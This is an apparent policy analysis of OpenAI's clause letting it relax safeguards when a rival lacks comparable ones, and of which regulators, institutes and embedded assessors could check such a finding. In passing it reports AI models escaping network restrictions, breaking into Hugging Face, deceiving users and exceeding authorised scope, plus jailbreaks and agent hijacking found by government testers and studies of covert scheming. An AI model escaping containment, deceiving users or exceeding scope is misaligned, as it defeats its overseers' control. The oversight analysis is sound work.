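Outsiders can't always check the figures a company publishes. In 2026, to help the industry agree on a common metric, OpenAI released figures on its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such figures are hard to compare between companies.

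OpenAI has much the same problem in judging its rivals. In a November 2026 essay on human control of AI, it wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". But to use section 4.3, it must rigorously confirm that another developer lacks comparable safeguards. If OpenAI meant this, it could hardly have met that condition in autumn 2026, except perhaps for an open-weight model.

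So the claim about outsiders is correct but too narrow. If neither the company nor its critics can see the rival's safeguards, a wrong finding could stand because nobody can refute it.

### Nobody has to undo a mistake

Section 4.3 sets no end date for an adjustment and does not require OpenAI to reverse one. OpenAI does commit more generally to reviewing whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. This might not help after a mistaken adjustment, because the lowered safeguards could be working as expected even though OpenAI was wrong about the rival. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI promised more broadly to reassess safeguards "if new evidence emerges". That could include new evidence about a rival, but the promise sets no deadline and gives nobody outside the company a right to demand a review.

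The missing end date matters even if the company judges no worse than anyone else would. Suppose OpenAI considers the question once a year and has a 10% chance each time of wrongly finding that the conditions hold. If a mistaken adjustment stays in force indefinitely, the chance that one is in force after five years is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If every adjustment lapsed after a year unless OpenAI confirmed it afresh, the chance in any given year would be 10%. (This assumes independent errors. A company that misjudges a rival once may well repeat the mistake, so an end date would help less than these figures suggest.)

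There is also no way to appeal the decision. The rival is best able to correct a false belief about its safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't have to name the rival or consult it. Employees who objected, or board members who wanted to reverse the decision, would depend mostly on information the company had gathered itself.

### One company's finding becomes the next company's reason

Suppose companies A and B both start with a protection level of 100 on some scale. In each round, one company underestimates the other's level by 15% and sets its own 5% above that estimate.

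| Round | Who acts | Rival's actual protection | What the company believes | Its own new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| 2 | B | 89.3 | 75.9 | 79.7 |
| 3 | A | 79.7 | 67.7 | 71.1 |
| 4 | B | 71.1 | 60.4 | 63.5 |
| 5 | A | 63.5 | 53.9 | 56.6 |

Each round multiplies protection by 0.8925 (0.85 × 1.05), leaving about 57% of the original level after five rounds. Each company sincerely believes it is 5% more protective than its rival when it is about 11% less protective.

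Without the misjudgement, protection would not fall, because Company A would correctly see B at 100 and its promise to stay more protective would require at least 105. With a 5% margin, protection would start to fall only if a company underrated its rival's level by more than about 4.8% (1 − 1/1.05). Offsetting a 15% error would require a margin of nearly 18%. OpenAI promises a level "more protective" than the rival's but gives no margin.

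The main danger in this example is therefore a biased finding, but random errors can also reduce protection. Suppose the companies are as likely to overrate each other by 15% as to underrate each other by that amount. Protection still falls, because a company may lower its safeguards after a low estimate but doesn't have to raise them after a high one. Reaching 57% would take about 14 rounds on average instead of five.

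Protection can fall even when companies' findings are accurate. If one company's protection is 30 and everyone else's is 100, each of the others could correctly find that it may drop to 31.5. The promise to stay more protective stops them from falling below the weakest company but lets them fall almost to its level.

In practice, protection isn't a single number, and the condition on overall risk should block some of these rounds. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under section 4.3, so there is no evidence that such a slide has happened.

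The companies' policies are linked closely enough that weaker safeguards at one could lead to weaker safeguards at others. Anthropic now plans to follow the stricter recommendations it makes for the whole industry only where it is confident that competitors do too. If OpenAI announced that it was lowering its safeguards, Anthropic would find it hard to have that confidence. The announcement is meant to let the public check OpenAI's decision, but it would also give the next company a reason to do less.

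### What critics said in April 2025

When OpenAI added the clause, the strongest criticism was about motive. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". He thought competitive pressure really drove its decisions, and that the clause was a sign of a coming race to the bottom. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accused AI companies of racing to build uncontrollable systems while admitting that the risks are massive.

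Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, found it useful that companies share their thinking, but worried that they might downgrade risks just as their systems came close to posing them. She was commenting on the revision as a whole, which also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. Other experts praised the update, for example for its clearer risk categories.

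In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz assessed the clause more sympathetically. He argued that it would create good incentives if everyone agreed on what counts as dangerous. A reckless company would gain less of an advantage, because its competitors could follow, and OpenAI would draw public attention to the recklessness. But he also thought the clause would be easy to use "as an excuse when it doesn't apply", especially if the competitor was well behind.

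Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to name the other company and explain what it was doing wrong. He also worried that two companies might each call the other the reckless one, as A and B do in the example. To prevent this, he suggested allowing an adjustment only if a trusted third party finds that OpenAI's model is no more capable than the rival's and that its safeguards clearly include all of the rival's and more. Under this rule, neither A nor B could have made its first cut.

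The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the section on marginal risk "good", although its author does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals. The essay argues that a public promise to do so is better than none, and that the section might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. A company without such a section might relax its safeguards anyway and say nothing.

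Coggins and colleagues read the framework as requesting some safety measures but requiring none. They conclude that it allows the CEO to deploy more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do so. This fairly describes the CEO's powers. However, part of their reasoning is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of every voluntary policy, however strict its wording. That is an argument against relying on voluntary policies in general, and it does little to show whether this clause makes a policy worse.

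### The case for letting the company decide

Some people think companies should keep this power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the Trump administration's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said companies should manage any safety risks themselves, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Gallagher criticizes self-regulation but acknowledges that there was a reasonable case for letting companies lead, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation couldn't keep up. She also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

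Expertise is a good reason to let a company assess its own model, but a weaker one here, because the disputed facts concern a rival's model. OpenAI's staff know how to test for dangerous abilities in biology, for example, but they don't know how many accounts a rival bans. They could also give expert evidence and let someone else decide.

Speed matters a great deal when a company has to add protection. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has built a control system that can stop further model output from research work within 35 seconds of an order. Nobody would want such a shutdown to wait for a committee. Lowering safeguards is less urgent, because a delay usually costs the company money but leaves the public as well protected as before. The exception would be an emergency in which the world needed the model to defend itself, as Anthropic imagined in 2023.

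The argument from secrecy is stronger, because proof that a rival's safeguards are weak might include a working method for getting past them, and publishing it would help attackers. But a company could still show the evidence to someone in confidence. OpenAI has been willing to involve outsiders in equally sensitive work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment, under special security measures.

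Defenders can also point out that OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge an adjustment. A company that cut its safeguards on a flimsy pretext would risk embarrassment, and journalists would try to find out which rival it meant. Public acknowledgment would be a better check if OpenAI had to publish its reasons before the change took effect.

The hardest argument to answer is that no outside judge is competent to decide. A judge would need access to both companies' models and safeguards, and staff able to test them. Without these, an outsider might decide more slowly than the company and just as badly. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI now wants common standards, partly because its September pause hurt it competitively. It accepts that applying them will require "some degree of judgment", and its proposal leaves open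 how anyone would enforce them.

If nobody outside the company can make a reliable finding, the company may not be able to either. When the evidence is too poor for either, it is safer to make no finding and keep the safeguards.

### How companies have treated their own commitments

Competitive pressure does not always lead a company to release a finished model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it described its work to users. OpenAI held the model back even though it was less lazy than its predecessors.

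*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that Astra 6.1 was more prone to deception than earlier models. The announcement came just before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

OpenAI had already slowed its work twice. In August it paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment and held back its largest planned run, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. In September a model in training got past its network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

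These decisions count against Marcus's view that competitive pressure really governs OpenAI. They also show self-judgement working, since OpenAI decided against its own commercial interest. But in each case the company was reacting to the capabilities or behaviour of its own models, and one of them had recently broken into another company. If OpenAI overrated a rival's model, it would get no such warning. Jackson gives OpenAI credit but still thinks it shouldn't be the one to decide, partly because its competitors may be less careful.

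The disputed cases mostly involve unclear rules. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment when such a model is used internally on a large scale. Gallagher reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that can also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

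OpenAI has a better argument here than its critics allow. The framework's table of requirements lists the misalignment safeguards without any condition about autonomy, but its description of the risk mentions autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted this when the framework came out and said it was "not clear" whether both were necessary. So the rule probably was ambiguous. But OpenAI, which wrote the rule, settled the question in favour of the weaker requirement, and no independent body could resolve the dispute before the model shipped.

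Google had a similar dispute that month over Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. An update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

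The clearest apparent breach involves xAI. In August 2025 its framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

Companies can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it, as Anthropic did when it gave up its commitment to pause. Gallagher points out that Anthropic had also written a separate, much thinner document to comply with California's law, so its more detailed promises remained voluntary. Even where the law applies, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI's first framework promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluation results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the company ignored this promise and calls the optional reviews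 in the 2025 version "weaker but more honest".

This record is not a fair sample, because Gallagher draws on the Midas Project, a watchdog that looks for violations, while most of the evidence of restraint comes from OpenAI's own announcements. Still, it suggests that companies can act firmly when their own model is visibly misbehaving, but tend to choose the convenient reading of a vague rule. Section 4.3 leaves its key terms undefined, so a decision under it would probably resemble OpenAI's decision in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute more than its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

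### Self-judging clauses in international law

Governments have argued for decades about a similar problem. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The exception applies only in certain circumstances, such as "war or other emergency in international relations". Some governments have read the words "it considers" to mean that nobody else can question the decision.

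A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel rejected this reading in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods passing through Russia to Central Asia. Russia invoked the security exception and argued that the panel could not review its use. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, took the same position.

The panel held that it could decide for itself, as a matter of fact, whether an emergency existed. It gave Russia wide discretion to define its essential security interests and to decide which measures were necessary to protect them, as long as Russia acted in good faith and the measures were plausibly connected to those interests. Russia won because the panel found that there was an emergency and that the restrictions were not implausible as a response to it.

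The International Court of Justice had taken a related approach in 2008, in a dispute between Djibouti and France. A treaty let France refuse legal assistance if France itself considered its essential interests at stake. The court held that France still had to use this discretion in good faith, and that it had broken the treaty by not giving Djibouti reasons for its refusal.

Section 4.3 could be divided in the same way. Whether the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected is a question of fact. So is whether OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective, because OpenAI promises to keep them at that level, not merely to believe that it has. Only the effect on overall risk is left to OpenAI's own judgment ("we assess"), and even there a reviewer could ask whether that judgment was honest and plausible, so the first-person wording doesn't by itself prevent review.

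The comparison fails when it comes to who would review the decision. WTO members have agreed by treaty to let panels hear their disputes, so Ukraine had a right to bring one. OpenAI wrote its framework alone and can rewrite it, and the framework gives the people a bad decision would endanger no right to bring a complaint. The case for deference is also weaker, because governments are responsible for national security, while a company using a competitor clause is partly protecting its market position.

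The evidence would also be harder to get. The panel could rely on public facts about the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, including United Nations resolutions and other countries' sanctions, but there is no such public record of a rival's account monitoring.

A right to review also doesn't guarantee that anyone will obey the result. In 2022, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium that the United States had defended under the same exception. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to a body that had no members left to hear the case. And Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for its ruling. An AI company would probably have replaced the model in question several times in that period.

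## Who outside the company can check the judgement today

No court or panel exists to hear complaints about a competitor clause, so anyone checking a finding would have to use powers or access held for another purpose. They would need access to both OpenAI's and the rival's models and safeguards, permission to publish the result, and a way to stop OpenAI if its finding was wrong. As of November 2026, the European Commission comes closest to meeting these requirements, but only for models on the European market.

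### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and heavier ones on developers of the most capable models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". A developer can show that it complies by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, require access to a model, order a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

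Suppose OpenAI used section 4.3 to lower the biology safeguards on a model it sells in Europe. Under the Code, a developer sends a report on each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before release, and updates it as the risks change. The report also covers material changes in the risk landscape, so OpenAI would presumably have to explain in it what its rival had done. If the rival follows the Code too, the AI Office already has the rival's report and can compare the two, which OpenAI can't do.

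The AI Office would be checking a different judgement, though. A signatory of the Code may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. This doesn't require anyone to decide whether a rival's model has crossed OpenAI's High threshold. The Code's rule is in one respect stricter than section 4.3, because on a plain reading a rival's carelessness doesn't make an unacceptable risk acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, and it could try to include a comparison with other models.

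The Code lets a developer rely on a comparison with another model in two situations, but only if the developer has enough knowledge to support the comparison.

A developer has lighter duties under the Code if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, it need not publish summaries of its framework and model reports. The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also have enough visibility into the reference model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this visibility for a developer's own models. For someone else's model, the developer needs all the relevant information, including access to the parameters.

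OpenAI could meet that standard for an open-weight model but not for a rival's closed model, because rivals don't share the parameters of their closed models. The Code therefore requires far more knowledge of the other model for a fairly minor reduction in paperwork than OpenAI's clause explicitly requires for a reduction in safeguards. The Code also uses a safe system as its reference, as the transport principle GAMAB does.

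In the other situation, the Code exempts signatories from their usual duty to protect a model's parameters from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The developer needs to know only what the open model can do, which it can find out by testing a copy. This condition is stricter than Google DeepMind's, which a public model of roughly equal capability can satisfy. In both situations the developer makes the initial judgement, but under the Act the Commission could ask for the evidence and run its own tests.

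Access for independent evaluators might help outsiders more than either comparison. Signatories are to give enough of these evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safety constraints, although a "similarly safe" model may be exempt. An evaluator with this access at two companies could compare their models without being blocked by the refusals that ordinary customers meet. Evaluators can publish their findings, normally within 30 business days, and the developer may not retaliate against them for testing in good faith. However, developers choose the evaluators, using criteria that the developers themselves write and publish.

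The Commission may have little to examine if a company keeps its most dangerous model in-house or doesn't offer it in Europe, and section 4.3 covers even rivals that merely "develop" such a model. Confidentiality rules also restrict what the Commission can publish about either company.

### California and other American states

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Nobody has to approve a material change to the framework, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after making it.

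Whether OpenAI would have to justify a competitor adjustment depends on which document describes the safeguards it wants to lower. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of its approach to "specific regulatory obligations". If that framework describes the safeguards, OpenAI would have to amend it and explain why. OpenAI could not simply invoke section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, because that clause isn't in the document the law makes it follow. If only the Preparedness Framework describes the safeguards, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 doesn't require an explanation.

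The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's own models and how the developer manages it. A false claim that OpenAI remained more protective than its rival might break this rule, but one about how dangerous the rival's model is would be harder to fit under it, because that model isn't OpenAI's. SB 53 also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it deals better with a company that lies about a rival than with one that sincerely misjudges it.

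California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces SB 53, and his lawsuit against OpenAI suggests what he could do about a bad finding. He sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleged a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which is much older than any AI statute. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. If a court accepted that argument, promises in a voluntary policy, such as the promise to stay more protective than a rival, could have legal consequences even where SB 53 doesn't cover them.

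California's attorney general can also demand evidence. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September and added that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. Several of OpenAI's main rivals are also based in California, so in principle the state could question both companies in a comparison. It would have much less power over a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

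In practice a company can be slow to answer. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI had supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed reports, and no court has tested the allegations. If the complaint is right, the state struggled to get records about an attack that OpenAI itself had announced, and it would probably find it no easier to get OpenAI's private assessment of a competitor.

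Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. A court could block a decision this way, but it would act late. The suit came nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Hugging Face also knew that someone had attacked it, but a mistaken finding about a rival has no obvious victim until somebody misuses the model that OpenAI has made easier to misuse.

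Other state measures would help somewhat, but none is designed to settle a claim about a rival. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 and also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Permanent staff should help, because they would at least be reading the frameworks before anything went wrong.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor checking whether OpenAI had followed its own framework would have good reason to examine any adjustment made under section 4.3. The auditor could read OpenAI's file on the rival and might find, for instance, that "rigorously confirm" had meant two afternoons of testing through the public interface. But an auditor with access only to OpenAI could not check whether its evidence about the rival was correct.

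Two other California bills deal with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither bill, in its 2025 form, provided for a finding about a competitor's model.

### Government testing institutes

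The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government-funded and can test several developers' models. They are probably the public bodies best qualified to judge what a rival's model can do.

US CAISI and UK AISI need a company's consent to access its models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both as voluntary. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 within the United States would have stopped UK AISI, though not necessarily CAISI, from comparing that model with others.

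CAISI's work with OpenAI also shows why a quick look at safeguards isn't enough. In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT agent, after OpenAI had given CAISI's staff early access to learn how the system worked. It found two new weaknesses that could let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. Even with expert staff and OpenAI's cooperation, CAISI at first wrongly thought the product's other protections made these weaknesses useless to attackers. After further analysis it got around those protections by combining the weaknesses with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

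A competitor could easily have misused the evidence from AISI's 2026 tests of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but AISI could not properly test that version.

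A competitor could have cited the jailbreak to argue that OpenAI lacked comparable safeguards. The finding came from a respected public body, but it concerned a configuration that OpenAI said it had already replaced. An institute would need to retest the product after each major fix for its findings to be useful in applying a competitor clause.

CAISI has also compared models from China's DeepSeek with American ones, and reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's were far easier to jailbreak. This comes close to a finding that a rival lacks comparable safeguards. But CAISI was not applying any company's policy, and didn't consider whether an American developer should lower its own protection as a result.

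Neither institute can stop a release. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim objected that the public therefore had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe, though he accepted that the improved safeguards might well be robust. If AISI had tested both models and thought OpenAI had misjudged its rival in making a competitor adjustment, it could tell OpenAI and perhaps publish something, but OpenAI could go ahead with the adjustment anyway.

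### The White House accord

In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the commitment as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls".

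The accord's assessments cover each company's own controls, so it does not provide for a finding about a rival. The assessments might still inform one if all six companies let outsiders examine their safeguards and the results are published in comparable form, because a company could then read its rival's assessment before making a judgement. But Chinese developers of open-weight models did not sign, and a competitor clause is most likely to come up first over a model like theirs.

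### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside a company and sees non-public information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
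| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Covers less than METR had proposed |
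| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

All four are examining whether OpenAI's models misbehave on their own initiative. This work matters, especially after the Hugging Face breach, but a competitor adjustment in biology would depend mostly on how well safeguards stop malicious users. None of the four is assigned to measure how long a novice would need to get past OpenAI's classifiers, so they could complete their assessments without learning whether OpenAI's safeguards were more protective than a rival's.

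In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's primary function. They would therefore not check a section 4.3 finding.

#### What the assessors may see

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will work on site with a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one that the company uses only internally. They may read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts from training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested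 and what OpenAI refused. It acknowledges that its staff will not have employee-like access.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a larger effort, with six people inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months of work on four questions about one company's models. Checking all three findings under a competitor clause would also mean closely examining two companies' safeguards and attackers' behaviour. A serious check might therefore take at least as much effort, though much would depend on how good the companies' own records were.

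Critics have focused on what OpenAI withholds. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that employees help an assessor find blind spots. Boise State Public Radio carries the NPR report as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

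Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An assessor might learn in such a conversation that someone at OpenAI doubted a finding about a rival. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet. Brundage and colleagues, whose work on auditing appeared ten months earlier, would agree that standards are lacking.

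An employee might also hesitate to talk. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with outside investigators' work on the Hugging Face breach. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. He argues that the firings, justified or not, could discourage others.

#### Publication and disputes

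Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if this meaningfully affected its conclusions. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also affects competitor clauses, because if another company suspected OpenAI of keeping a dangerous, badly protected model in-house, Transluce could not publicly confirm this even if it had tested the model.

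Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to attest to something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms improve on those of an earlier pilot. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring that summer but published only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

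*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's principles for assessors also included time to fix findings before publication. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, since publishing an unfixed one could help attackers. But the longer an error in OpenAI's finding about a rival stays private, the longer OpenAI's lowered safeguards stay in place.

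Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee oversees decisions under the Preparedness Framework and will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce calls it an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which suggests that the criticism of the chief executive's role on it is indeed out of date. If Transluce found a badly reasoned competitor adjustment, it could therefore tell people with real authority. But its six weeks of work are on a different subject, and it cannot require the committee to act.

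A second Transluce assessment could come closer to checking the judgement. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan to provide information on how test results inform decisions to release a model. An assessor who saw how OpenAI made those decisions might notice if a rival's model had influenced one under section 4.2, which does not require OpenAI to announce that influence.

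#### Money and conflicts of interest

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its protocols also include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Screening people who will see secrets is reasonable, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over who examines it.

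Goodfire is a poor choice to judge OpenAI's claims about a competitor. It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, in an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but the prospect of another offer could still influence Goodfire's judgement.

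*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found similar problems across the industry. Most outside assessments relied on public information and products. Developers who granted deeper access usually did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The embedded pilots improve on this mainly because Apollo and Transluce have published some of their terms.

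### Anthropic's evaluators and an assessor in two companies

Anthropic has given six METR employees broader access, with company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's architecture.

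According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also explain publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. It compares the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is useful but flattering, because Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, while bank inspectors have authority that the bank cannot withdraw.

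METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without approval. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that helped OpenAI test gpt-oss, is in the lowest tier, where it carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. This is unfortunate for a competitor clause, because biology is one of the areas where a company is most likely to make a claim about a rival, and the outside group with the most relevant expertise has less freedom to contradict that claim.

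If Anthropic made a finding about OpenAI, METR assessors inside Anthropic could read its reasoning and question the staff who wrote it. But their access to Anthropic would not let them see which accounts OpenAI bans or how quickly it fixes a jailbreak. An assessor inside the rival is more useful for checking a claim about that rival. For example, if OpenAI believed that Anthropic's safeguards were weak, a published METR assessment from inside Anthropic could show that OpenAI was wrong.

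METR is about to work inside both companies, but it may not be able to make the comparison itself. Its work at OpenAI is much narrower in scope, covering one training run, and OpenAI says only that the terms are agreed. Both companies would also have to let METR combine what it learned at each. CNA cites a Reuters report that AI companies already worry about evaluators carrying proprietary information to rivals, so each would probably insist on keeping the two projects separate.

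METR has done something similar before, with the companies' agreement. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each developer a private report, then published a joint assessment after the participants approved what it could disclose. This is good evidence that one outsider can examine confidential information from several competitors without the arrangement breaking down. However, METR did not have to rule on one participant's claim about another, which would give the losing side a strong reason not to take part again.

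A competitor clause is about careless developers, which are the least likely to invite an embedded assessor. Anthropic and OpenAI may end up with a good deal of outside evidence about each other's safeguards but almost none about a company that publishes nothing and lets no assessors in.

### The Frontier Model Forum, researchers and journalists

The Frontier Model Forum could at least help competitors talk to one another. Its member companies fund it, and in 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. A member that thought another's safeguards were poor could ask about them before acting on that belief. The other could then correct any misunderstanding, which would prevent some mistakes with little effort.

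But the Forum is not an independent judge. Several members have or have had competitor clauses, so they share an interest in keeping them usable, and the Forum is unlikely to rule against the companies that fund it. It cannot examine a company without that company's consent or block a decision, and it does not represent developers outside it.

Independent researchers are freer because they can test any public product and compare several, as FAR.AI did with the safeguards of four leading models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a study from December 2024 that tested six frontier models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a goal. Researchers could repeat such comparisons quickly if a company announced a competitor adjustment and named the rival, but they would see only what a customer sees unless a company gave them more access.

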